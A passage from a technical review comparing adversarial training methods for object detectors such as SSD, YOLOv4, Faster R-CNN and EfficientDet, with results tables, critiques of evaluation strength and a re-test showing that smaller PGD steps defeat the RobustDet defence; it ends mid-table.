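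By this measure, classification training does at least as well as box training under every attack, which fits the paper's interpretation better than the raw scores do. But percentages can make a poor detector look robust. If a detector finds only the largest and clearest objects, those may be harder for an attacker to hide, so the detector keeps a high percentage of its low score.

The box-trained detector has the second-best score under the plain classification attack but by far the worst under DAG, although both attack class predictions. DAG changes the image only to fool candidates that the detector still classifies correctly, while the plain attack also acts on background candidates and those already fooled. A detector that has never trained on a direct attack on its class scores may have a weakness that only DAG fully exploits.

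If so, box training protects classification less than it appears to under the plain attack. An attacker who can use either method lowers the box-trained detector's score to 17.2 and the classification-trained detector's to 21.8.

### Weaker against their own attacks

Each single-task detector does better than the other under the attack it did not train on, contrary to what one would expect. Under the plain classification attack, the box-trained detector scores 23.7 and the classification-trained detector 21.8. Under the plain box attack, the classification-trained detector scores 32.2 and the box-trained detector 26.5.

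One-step training could produce this pattern. A network can learn to defeat one large step without becoming robust, because training can change the loss around each image so that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to a harmful image. Such images still exist within the budget, and an attack with several steps can find them. Each detector would then be weak against the several-step version of its own training attack, but the other detector would not, because it never adapted to that step.

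Zhang and Wang attacked the classification-trained and box-trained detectors with different numbers of PGD steps, and the scores stayed fairly stable as the number rose. This is some evidence that the detectors had not learned to defeat only a single-step attack, since their scores would then have collapsed. A weaker form of the same effect could still cause a loss of a few points.

Another possible reason is that classification attacks are better for training. In every version of the training, the weight update lowers the total loss, so a classification-trained detector is also trained to draw boxes on attacked images. If classification attacks disturb the shared backbone more than box attacks do, this training is harder and may prepare the detector for milder disturbances, including those from a box attack. That would explain both the 5.7-point gap under the box attack and the classification-trained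 detector's lower clean score, but not why the box-trained detector scores higher under the plain classification attack.

That lead is only 1.9 points, though, and the box-trained detector started 5.2 points higher on clean images. Zhang and Wang give one score for each combination and don't indicate how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training with different random seeds. The reversal under the box attack is more likely to be real than the other reversal.

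The paper doesn't separate these explanations. Repeating the comparison with many-step attacks during training would test the first. Measuring labels and boxes separately on the adversarially trained detectors would help test the second, but Zhang and Wang made that measurement only on the standard detector.

### Why did total-loss training come last?

The total-loss detector has the lowest score on clean images, under the classification attack and under RAP. In the other two columns, its score is between those of the single-task detectors. Zhang and Wang attribute this to conflict between the gradients of the two task losses, which makes an attack on the summed loss poorly suited to either task.

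Under attack, the total-loss detector keeps about the same percentage of its clean score as the classification-trained detector does, or more. It therefore seems to be worse at detection in general, rather than especially vulnerable to attack, and an explanation has to show why total-loss training hurts ordinary detection so much. If the attack images were too weak, as the idea of conflict suggests, the detector should have kept more clean accuracy, since weak attacks leave the training images closer to clean ones. Images that were too hard would fit the low clean score better, and a total-loss step should raise the total loss most, at least while the loss is close to linear. But harder training images should also add some robustness, and there is little sign of that in the raw scores.

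The comparison with MTD also changes two things at once. MTD avoids mixed gradients, and it makes two attacks per image and keeps the stronger one. A fairer baseline would make two total-loss attacks from different random starts and keep the one with the higher loss. Another useful control would choose between the classification and box candidates at random. If a detector trained this way did as well as MTD, the benefit would come from training on two kinds of attack, and the selection in step 4 would be unnecessary. Zhang and Wang report neither control.

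One-step training may hurt because the network can adapt to the particular step used. A mixture of attacks might also help because alternating unpredictably between two different steps gives the network less opportunity to adapt to either. Consistent with this explanation, MTD's gain is concentrated under the plain classification attack, where it scores higher than both single-task detectors. The ranking may not carry over to other detectors, since Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, found that total-loss training outperformed MTD on YOLOv4.

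### What happens to clean images

Some of the adversarially trained detectors score higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. The total-loss detector scores 40.8 under RAP but 38.7 without any attack. Zhang and Wang also tested the MTD detector on DAG and RAP perturbations computed on five other detectors, and it scored between 49.1 and 49.5, compared with 48.0 on clean images. These detectors were trained only on perturbed images, so a harmless perturbation may slightly improve their scores by making an image more like their training data.

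Dong and colleagues examined this conflict in an MTD-trained SSD. They trained it for a few more steps on one batch of images and measured how the loss changed on another. Further training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images, as expected. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean ones, and training on clean images raised it on most attacked ones by a smaller amount. The detector also became less confident. Among boxes with confidence above 0.3, the typical value was only about 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 under either attack.

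A later paper reports that MTD lowers clean mAP by nearly 30 points, from 77.5 to 48.0. However, the 77.5 comes from that paper's own standard SSD, which has no batch normalization and started from a trained model, while the 48.0 is copied from the 2019 paper. Compared with a standard detector trained in the same way as the MTD detector, MTD lowered clean mAP by 24.1 points.

Batch normalization, which rescales a network's features using averages from the training images, may account for much of that cost. Zhang and Wang kept it in their SSD. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, trained SSD with MTD both with and without it:

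| MTD-trained SSD | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with batch normalization | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| without batch normalization | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 |

Their budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value, so their scores under attack aren't comparable with those from 2019. Their description also doesn't make clear whether both versions used the same optimiser. Even so, robustness improved and the clean score rose by 17.5 points, more than the 13.2-point gap between the best and worst training attacks in the 2019 comparison. A design choice unrelated to the attack can evidently matter as much as the attack, and the four training attacks might rank differently on an SSD without batch normalization.

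### Other backbones, detectors and COCO

Zhang and Wang then applied MTD to other networks. They tested SSD with a ResNet-50 or DarkNet-53 backbone, YOLOv3, and two relatives of SSD called RFB and FSSD. On PASCAL VOC, MTD raised these detectors' mAP from below 1 to between 22.9 and 29.4 under DAG, and from below 9 to between 39.1 and 48.7 under RAP. On COCO, a 20-step RAP attack reduced the standard SSD's mAP from 39.8 to 2.8 and the MTD version's from 27.8 to 16.5. The five other MTD-trained detectors had clean scores of 18.0 to 24.7 and lost 1.6 to 3.1 points each. MTD therefore works on a range of detectors, but these tests included no detector trained on classification, box or total-loss attacks alone. The 2019 ranking of the four training attacks therefore comes from tests of one detector on one dataset.

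## Can the task losses be combined into a better training attack?

Zhang and Wang's MTD attacks the classification loss and the box-regression loss separately, because training with attacks on their sum had produced a poor detector. However, attacking the sum takes less compute because it needs only one attack per image. Chen and colleagues tried to improve the summed attack by preventing any single very large term from dominating it.

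### Clipping the losses

Their remedy is to stop counting a loss once it passes a threshold β:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min\{L_{cls}(x+\delta),\, \beta_{cls}\} + \min\{L_{box}(x+\delta),\, \beta_{box}\}$$

Above the threshold, the clipped loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so the attack only increases losses that are still below the threshold. The idea comes from work on universal perturbations for classifiers, where one perturbation has to fool the classifier on many images and clipping keeps any single image from dominating. The objects in a photograph also share one perturbation, so Chen and colleagues made a second version that clips both losses separately for each object.

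Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog and a car has reached the following invented losses, and the threshold is 6.

| Term | Loss | After clipping | Still has a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, class | 9.0 | 6.0 | no |
| dog, box | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| car, class | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| car, box | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |

The detector gives the dog's true class a probability of about 0.0001 and the car's 0.61. The dog is already misclassified, but in an unclipped sum its class score would still have a weight of almost 1 in the gradient, against 0.39 for the car's. Clipping each object's losses separately removes the dog's class term, so the next step uses only the car's class loss and the two box losses. Clipping the task totals instead would remove the car's class loss too, because the two class losses add up to 9.5, which is over the threshold. The attack would then use only the box losses,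 even though the detector still recognises the car.

DAG drops fooled candidates much earlier, since a classification loss of 6 corresponds to a true-class probability of only 0.0025.

Their third version, class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), keeps the clipping for each object and gives every class in the image equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j \in c} \big[ \min\{\ell_{cls,j},\, \beta\} + \min\{\ell_{box,j},\, \beta\} \big]$$

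Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the number of candidates matched to objects of class $c$, and each $\ell$ is the loss of one candidate. If nine candidates match people and one matches a dog, the dog gets half of the weight in the attack's loss instead of a tenth. Only the attack uses this weighting, and the detector is still trained to lower its ordinary total loss.

### What clipping and weighting each contribute

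Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an SSD on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8 and attacked it with ten PGD steps. The table gives mAP for different thresholds on the task totals. The last column gives mAP under an attack on CWAT's clipped and weighted loss.

| Thresholds in training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
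| 2 for both | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 for both | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 for both | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| 8 for both | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 for class, 6 for box | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 14.6 |

Compared with no clipping, a threshold of 6 raises the score by 4.5 points under the classification attack, 2.4 under the box attack and 3.2 under the class-weighted attack. It lowers the score on clean images by 3.9 points.

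The clean score falls steadily as the threshold rises from 2 to 8, but jumps back to 46.9 when the threshold is removed. The fall is expected if a higher threshold allows a harsher attack, but then removing the threshold should give the lowest score. If losses in the unclipped attack often climb far above 8, a few very large terms might weaken the attack on everything else in the image, which would fit Chen and colleagues' account. They report only one score per setting, so the jump could also come from variation between training runs.

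No clipping threshold is best on every test. Clipping the classification loss at 2 and the box-regression loss at 6 gives a score 9.9 points higher on clean images than clipping both at 6, but 3.2 points lower under the box attack and 5.1 points lower under the class-weighted attack. With the lower classification threshold, the training attack stops increasing the classification loss early and mostly increases the box loss. Zhang and Wang's box-trained detector also had a high clean score and did comparatively badly under the box attack. Chen and colleagues chose 6 for both losses after comparing scores on the same test images they used for their final results, which slightly favours the chosen setting.

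The next table compares the three versions with MTD, which Chen and colleagues trained with their own implementation.

| Training attack | VOC, clean | VOC, classification | VOC, box | COCO, clean | COCO, classification | COCO, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification | 46.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 | – | – | – |
| box | 51.9 | 14.6 | 27.9 | – | – | – |
| MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
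| sum, totals clipped | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| sum, clipped per object | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| sum, clipped per object, classes weighted (CWAT) | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

On PASCAL VOC, the unclipped sum was 4.8 points behind MTD under the classification attack and 4.1 behind under the box attack. Clipping the totals closed nearly all of the first gap and more than half of the second. Clipping per object put the sum ahead of MTD under both attacks and on clean images, where the gain was largest.

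Class weighting lowered every score on PASCAL VOC by about half a point. On COCO it raised scores by 4.2 points under the classification attack, 1.5 under the box attack and 2.6 on clean images. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to COCO images having more objects from more classes, which leaves more for the weights to balance. They did not train an unclipped version on COCO, so the contribution of clipping there is unknown.

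Training on the classification loss alone still gives the best VOC score under the plain classification attack, ahead of every combined method. The comparison may be unfair because the two single-loss rows probably describe Zhang and Wang's 2019 detectors, which started from random weights. The clean scores in those rows match the 2019 scores to the decimal.

The box term may also contribute less to the attack than one would expect from the formula. An attack on both losses with per-object clipping reduced the CWAT detector to 22.4 mAP, the same as the classification attack alone. Each attack reduced the detector trained with per-object clipping to 22.9. Only class weighting made the joint attack stronger, lowering the two detectors' mAP to 19.9 and 20.3, respectively. Li, Chen and Hu later re-tested CWAT and found no significant advantage over the plain sum.

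### Adding the objectness loss

SSD has only two losses to combine. YOLOv4 also has an objectness loss, and Choi and Tian measured how much damage attacking each of the three does. They used two sets of driving images. KITTI has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight driving-related classes. The clean detector scored 80.10 mAP on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO_traffic. The table shows how many points of mAP each attack removed at a budget of 8.

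| Loss attacked | KITTI, one step | KITTI, ten steps | COCO_traffic, one step | COCO_traffic, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box regression | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| classification | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |
| sum of all three | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |

With ten steps, the objectness attack removed 45.17 points more on KITTI than the stronger of the classification and box-regression attacks, and 43.50 points more on COCO_traffic. (Choi and Tian's abstract gives these differences as percentages.) Even at a budget of 2, the objectness attack removed 42.64 points on KITTI, while the classification attack removed 0.87.

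The classification attack's weakness on YOLOv4 is surprising, because the same kind of attack left SSD with almost no accuracy. But SSD's classification loss includes background, whereas YOLOv4's classification and box-regression losses cover only candidates matched to objects. Only the objectness loss trains YOLOv4 to tell whether an object is present. Choi and Tian observed many false detections under the objectness attack and far fewer under the other two. They suggest that classification and box regression both depend heavily on objectness.

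Attacking the sum was almost as effective as attacking objectness alone when the attacker took ten steps, which suggests that objectness dominates the sum. YOLOv4's box-regression loss is

$$1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{\rho^2}{c^2} + \alpha v$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both, and $\alpha v$ penalises a wrong ratio of width to height. The first three terms together cannot exceed 2 for any candidate. The objectness loss has no such ceiling, and it adds up over thousands of background candidates.

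For training, Choi and Tian extended MTD's rule to three candidates. The trainer takes one signed step on each loss, keeps the attacked image with the highest total loss, and then updates the network on that image and the clean one together:

$$\bar{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in \{x'_{obj},\, x'_{box},\, x'_{cls}\}} L(\theta, x', y), \qquad \min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, \bar{x}, y)$$

Choi and Tian compared this *objectness-aware* training with five other training attacks. They used one-step attacks for all of the training and tested the resulting detectors with ten-step PGD, with a budget of 4 in both cases.

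| Training attack | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, total-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 28.43 | 28.63 | 22.17 | 22.29 |
| box | 37.86 | 37.61 | 33.23 | 32.10 |
| classification | 39.29 | 39.70 | 31.71 | 31.58 |
| objectness | 49.43 | 48.83 | 33.30 | 32.69 |
| sum of all three | 39.65 | 40.65 | 34.58 | 33.44 |
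| MTD | 36.13 | 35.94 | 33.26 | 33.20 |
| objectness-aware | 42.26 | 41.86 | 34.77 | 33.61 |

On KITTI, training on objectness alone works best. It beats objectness-aware training by about 7 points under both attacks, even though objectness-aware training includes the objectness attack among its candidates. Either the rule often kept one of the other candidates, or results vary considerably between runs. Choi and Tian don't report how often each candidate was kept or any results from repeated runs.

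The choice of training loss made little difference on COCO_traffic. Almost any adversarial training added 9 to 13 points, and all six adversarially trained detectors scored within about 3 points of each other. Objectness-aware training beat training on the plain sum of the losses by less than 0.2 points, and training on objectness beat training on boxes by 0.07 points under the objectness attack.

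The total-loss attack follows the objectness attack so closely that the two test attacks in this comparison are in effect the same. The results show which training defends YOLOv4 against attacks on objectness, where the undefended detector is weakest. Choi and Tian report no scores for the trained detectors under classification or box attacks or on clean images, so it is unknown whether the 21-point gain on KITTI comes with lower accuracy in those conditions.

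### Does objectness ease the gradient conflict?

Choi and Tian explain their results by how the adversarial images for each loss are distributed. They attacked each loss many times on one KITTI image and plotted the resulting images with t-SNE. The images from classification attacks and from box attacks formed separate regions, while those from objectness attacks overlapped with both. They argue that an attack on classification or boxes alone therefore tends to neglect the other task, while an attack on objectness can reach a middle region where it harms all three tasks. Objectness alone works best on KITTI but not on COCO_traffic, and they suggest this is because the gradients of the classification and box-regression losses conflict more on KITTI.

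The map is weak support for this. Points that lie between two groups on a t-SNE map may not lie between them in the space of images, and Choi and Tian acknowledge in a footnote that separate regions do not rule out an attack on both tasks at once. The suggestion about KITTI is a guess after the fact, because they did not measure the conflict on either dataset.

A simpler explanation is that objectness determines whether YOLOv4 reports a detection. An attack that corrupts objectness therefore ruins the final output regardless of the class and box gradients, and training on that attack strengthens the detector where it is most vulnerable. This explanation does not require the gradients to conflict, but it does not account for the difference between the two datasets.

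### Attacks as training material for ordinary images

An attack can also serve as *data augmentation*, the practice of altering training images so that a network generalises better. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) used MTD's selection rule this way. They wanted to improve accuracy on clean images and resistance to natural corruption such as noise, blur and snow, rather than defend against an attacker. Their method, Det-AdvProp, adapts AdvProp, an earlier technique for classifiers.

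After selecting one of two single-step attacks, the trainer updates the network on the clean and attacked versions of each image together, but runs them through separate batch normalization layers because their statistics differ. After training, the trainer discards the layers for attacked images, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The perturbation budget is usually 1, compared with the usual 8 for defence.

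Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this on EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, using sizes from the small D0 to the large D5. The next table compares ways of choosing the attack. Each cell gives the average COCO score on clean images, then the score on COCO-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the test images at five strengths.

| Training | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean images only | 46.8 / 28.8 | 49.3 / 30.1 | 51.3 / 31.4 |
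| box attack | 47.1 / 30.0 | 49.6 / 31.7 | 51.6 / 33.1 |
| classification attack | 47.2 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 32.6 | 51.7 / 33.6 |
| total-loss attack | 47.1 / 30.4 | 49.6 / 32.7 | 51.6 / 33.4 |
| both attacks, each with its own batch normalization | 46.7 / 30.6 | 49.2 / 32.5 | 51.3 / 33.5 |
| stronger of the two (Det-AdvProp) | 47.6 / 30.8 | 49.8 / 32.8 | 51.8 / 33.7 |

Chen, Xie and colleagues describe the total-loss attack as about the same as, or worse than, the attack on classification alone. "About the same" is more accurate, because the total-loss attack is never more than 0.2 points behind in the table and is once 0.1 ahead. They attribute the result to gradients that point in different directions and partly cancel out. However, the two attacks would also be nearly identical, without any cancelling, if the classification gradient were much larger than the box gradient, and the scores fit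 that explanation at least as well.

A backdoored detector malfunctions when a hidden trigger appears in the image. One way to repair it is to fine-tune it on attacked images that imitate the trigger's effect. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that attacking the full loss disturbs the boxes needlessly and mixes in predictions for other objects. Its attack therefore raises only the classification loss, and only for the candidates matched to one chosen object.

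Det-AdvProp has the highest score in every column, but on clean images it leads the classification attack by only 0.4 points for D3 and 0.1 for D5. The rest of the recipe matters more than the choice of attack. When Chen, Xie and colleagues trained D3 with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training at the same budget of 1, the clean score fell to 45.3, 1.5 points below ordinary training, and the corrupted score was 29.9. Det-AdvProp, which uses the same rule for choosing the attack, reached 47.6 on clean images and 30.8 on corrupted ones. The difference must come mostly from the clean images and the separate normalization.

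Longer training does not explain the gain. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, so Chen, Xie and colleagues also trained D3 on clean images for 900 epochs instead of 300. Its score on clean images rose only from 46.8 to 47.0, and its score on corrupted images did not change.

In a separate test with attacks that aim for random wrong labels, they changed the labels only for anchors that cover objects, not for background anchors. The benefit almost disappeared, even at a budget of 5. They suspect that images that make a detector see objects in the background contain useful features. This result and the strong objectness attack on YOLOv4 suggest that an attack on a detector needs to act on background as well as objects.

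### Selecting one attack or summing the losses

A summed attack searches for one image that is bad for all tasks combined, whereas selection searches for the worst image for one task at a time. Clipping steers the summed attack towards many moderate errors rather than one very large error.

The experiments disagree about whether selecting one loss or summing them works better. On SSD and EfficientDet, selection did better than the unclipped sum, by 4 to 5 points under attack in Chen and colleagues' tests and by half a point or less in Det-AdvProp. On YOLOv4, the sum beat MTD in every column, by up to 4.7 points. A plausible explanation is that MTD selects only between the classification and box losses, so on YOLOv4 it leaves out the loss through which the detector is most vulnerable, which the sum includes.

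Selection also costs more. The table counts the work for one image and one weight update when each attack takes a single step.

| Training attack | Attack gradients | Candidates to compare | Images in the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| one loss, or a sum of losses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MTD | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Det-AdvProp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| objectness-aware | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Comparing candidates requires only one forward pass for each. A ten-step attack needs ten times as many attack gradients as a one-step attack, or 10 for a sum, 20 for MTD and 30 for the objectness-aware rule.

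In *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), Chen and colleagues count 23 back-propagations for ten-step MTD and 2 for their own method, CWAT. This comparison overstates the advantage of summing the losses. The 23 includes 2 for comparing the candidates, which needs no back-propagation, and Zhang and Wang's own MTD algorithm uses single-step attacks. Most of the reduction comes from *fast adversarial training*, a separate technique in which the trainer repeats each batch four times and carries the perturbation over between repeats, so each repeat needs only one attack step. Without it, a ten-step attack on the sum would need 11 back-propagations. MTD can also use this technique, as the "fast version" in Chen and colleagues' table does. On four graphics cards, fast CWAT ran 3.19 times as fast as MTD.

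### What the detector's design rules out

Objectness-aware training requires an objectness loss, which SSD, DETR and many recent detectors lack. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which describes a defence against attacks that slow a detector with false boxes, bases its adversarial training on YOLOv5's objectness loss. YOLOv8, the successor to YOLOv5, has no separate objectness output and uses its class scores to indicate whether an object is present. For such a detector, a classification attack that includes background candidates already has much of the effect of an objectness attack on YOLOv4, so a third attack, on objectness, would add nothing.

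*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports tests of patches meant to hide products from a shop's cameras. Patches trained to lower the objectness score worked well on YOLOv5. On Faster R-CNN, which also has an objectness output, lowering the class score was more effective. In every case, lowering both scores at once worked better than lowering either one alone.

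Clipping thresholds also depend on the detector. The threshold of 6 suits unbounded losses like SSD's. On YOLOv4, the box-regression loss of a single candidate is bounded and would never reach 6, and the objectness loss, which is summed over thousands of candidates, would need a different threshold. Det-AdvProp assumes that the detector has batch normalization, but LipSSD's experiments suggest removing it from an adversarially trained SSD. Lébé and colleagues warn more generally that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a specific attack objective, budget and loss, so it may transfer poorly to other attacks or architectures.

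## Does the choice of training loss still matter under stronger evaluation?

A detector's robustness score depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. In a paper first posted in 2023 and revised in February 2025, Li, Chen and Hu argued that earlier tests had been too weak. They trained SSD and Faster R-CNN with MTD, with CWAT and with plain total-loss attacks, then tested every detector against a stronger version of PGD. Under each attack, the three training methods scored within 1.4 points of each other. The initial weights mattered far more, making a ten-point difference on Faster R-CNN.

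### Why smaller steps make a stronger attack

A PGD attacker chooses the budget, the number of steps and the size of each step. According to Li, Chen and Hu, earlier tests of trained detectors used steps as large as the whole budget, so with a budget of 8, each step moved every pixel value by 8. They kept that budget but took 20 steps of 2. They had tried steps of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the budget, and a quarter did the most damage.

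Full-size steps leave the attacker very few options. From the clean image, the first step moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget. Each later step can only keep a value at the edge, return it to its original level, or move it from that level to either edge. After any number of steps, the change to each value is therefore −8, 0 or 8, while steps of 2 allow nine different changes. A random starting point adds a few more possibilities in both cases.

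Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value is raised by 5. With full-size steps, the attacker raises the value by 8, finds that the gradient now points down, and lowers it by 8. This repeats, so after 20 steps the value is back where it started. With steps of 2, the total increase goes from 2 to 4 to 6 and then alternates between 4 and 6, which are both 1 away from the best increase.

The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, but a full-size step on a real 300 by 300 colour image changes up to 270,000 values at once. By the end of the step, the gradient may be wrong for many of them. With very small steps, the attack can run out of steps instead. Twenty steps of 0.8 add up to 16, just enough to move a value from one edge of the budget to the other, with none left for changing direction.

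Taking several full-size steps still does more damage than taking one. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which Li, Chen and Hu consider mild, the MTD detector's mAP was 31.1 under a one-step classification attack and 22.1 under a ten-step attack.

Zhang and Wang reported that scores stayed stable as the number of attack steps rose, a common check on adversarial training. This result is weaker evidence if every step was as large as the perturbation budget, because the extra steps may have added too little to reveal a weakness. Their paper does not give the step size of its test attacks.

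### Three training methods under the same test

Li, Chen and Hu first trained each detector on clean PASCAL VOC images, then on attacked ones. SSD used 300-pixel images and 240 passes through the training set. Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet-50 backbone, used 1000-by-600-pixel images and 24 passes. The table gives AP50. The class-weighted attack raises both the classification and box-regression losses, using CWAT's weighting.

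| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | clean images | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| SSD | total loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | clean images | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
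| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |

Adversarial training still works, since every undefended detector falls to nearly zero and every adversarially trained one keeps at least 18 points. But MTD has lost the advantage it had in 2019, when it beat total-loss training by 10.8 points under the classification attack. Here it trails by 1.1 points on SSD and 0.8 on Faster R-CNN. Its clearest lead is 1.5 points, on clean images with Faster R-CNN.

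CWAT has no clear advantage under the class-weighted attack it trains on, either. It is 0.1 points ahead of total-loss training on SSD and 1.0 points behind on Faster R-CNN.

Li, Chen and Hu give one score for each combination. Without repeated training runs, gaps of about a point cannot show which method is best or that the methods are exactly equal. In this setting, the scores do rule out an advantage anywhere near as large as the 2019 one.

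All three methods raise both losses in some way. The comparison includes no detector adversarially trained with attacks on only one of the two losses, so it does not show whether training with box-regression attacks still produces the weakness to DAG that appeared in 2019. It also includes no YOLO detector, although the choice of training loss had its largest effect on YOLOv4.

According to the abstract, earlier work gave "a false sense of security", but for CWAT on SSD the correction is small. Chen and colleagues reported 22.4 under their classification attack, and the new figure is 21.0. Under the box attack, the figure rose from 36.7 to 38.5. The old and new scores come from separately trained detectors, so step size is not the only difference between them. The criticism fits another defence, RobustDet, much better.

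### How smaller steps defeated RobustDet

Dong and colleagues designed RobustDet, which Li, Chen and Hu call AARD, to ease the conflict they had found between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. An ordinary detector uses the same weights for both. RobustDet is an SSD that adjusts its weights to each image in three steps:

1. A separate network, the discriminator, examines the image and outputs a set of probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$.
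2. Each convolution layer stores $M$ alternative sets of weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, and mixes them in those proportions to get $\theta = \sum_i \pi_i \theta_i$.
3. The detector processes the image with the mixed weights.

Dong and colleagues trained RobustDet on 20-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8, using the attack settings from the MTD and CWAT papers. They expected attackers to target the discriminator, so they added a loss that makes the discriminator's outputs similar within each kind of image, clean or attacked, and separates the two kinds by a set margin. This loss raised the score under the classification attack from 37.3 to 41.5. A second version of RobustDet, which also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features, reached 45.9.

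Li, Chen and Hu tested RobustDet with its original code and trained weights. They kept the budget at 8 and changed only the step size.

| SSD on PASCAL VOC | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet, original test | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet, smaller steps | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| no defence, smaller steps | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

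RobustDet did slightly worse than the detector with no defence. Li, Chen and Hu found that its discriminator works only when the perturbation is large, and that several small updates easily evade it. A full-size first step adds strong noise that the discriminator can detect. After a small step, the discriminator probably still classifies the image as clean, so the detector keeps using weights that suit clean images and are easy to attack.

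RobustDet's high clean score now looks like a warning sign. In the original paper it was only 2.1 points below the standard SSD's, whereas MTD, CWAT and total-loss training each lowered the score by about 20 points or more. Dong and colleagues presented this small drop as a main advantage of their method. A detector would also get a high clean score if it used nearly ordinary weights on every image its discriminator classified as clean, but it would then be robust only while the discriminator was right. Dong and colleagues tested attacks of up to 20 steps and found strong robustness throughout, so their test did not expose this problem.

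*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) still repeats the original result that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images, and does not cite the re-evaluation. It proposes a different kind of defence, which compares the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation network and raises an alarm when they disagree.

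For comparison, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit built RobustDet's adjustable convolutions into a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. Its clean mAP was 19.8, compared with 30.2 for the ordinary version. A 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 16 reduced its mAP to 6.2 and the ordinary version's to 0.18. The budget was twice that of the original tests, so the 6.2 does not directly contradict the original 41.5. The loss of 10.4 points on clean images conflicts with the original claim that clean accuracy would barely fall, although Chen, Monteuuis and Petit think better training parameters could reduce the loss.

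### Starting from a robust backbone

Engineers usually train a detector's backbone to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, before they train the whole detector. If the backbone is pretrained, MTD and CWAT add attacks only when training the whole detector. Li, Chen and Hu instead started from a publicly available ResNet-50 backbone that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, using the AdamW optimiser and a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone, to preserve its existing robustness.

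| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Gain under classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | MTD | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 5.5 |
| SSD | CWAT | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 6.7 |
| SSD | total loss | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 4.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 12.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 13.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | total loss | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 13.2 |

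On Faster R-CNN, the new recipe adds more than 12 points under the classification attack, whichever attack it uses in training. The gain on SSD is about half as large, and Li, Chen and Hu attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's larger images. The recipe also raises clean scores, by about 3 points on SSD and 10 to 11 on Faster R-CNN. The only sign that the training loss still matters is on SSD, where CWAT beats total-loss training by 2.5 points. The two methods tie on Faster R-CNN.

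The recipe changes the starting weights, the optimiser and the learning rate together. To separate their effects, Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN several times using attacks on the total loss. The usual optimiser for these detectors is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Starting weights | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
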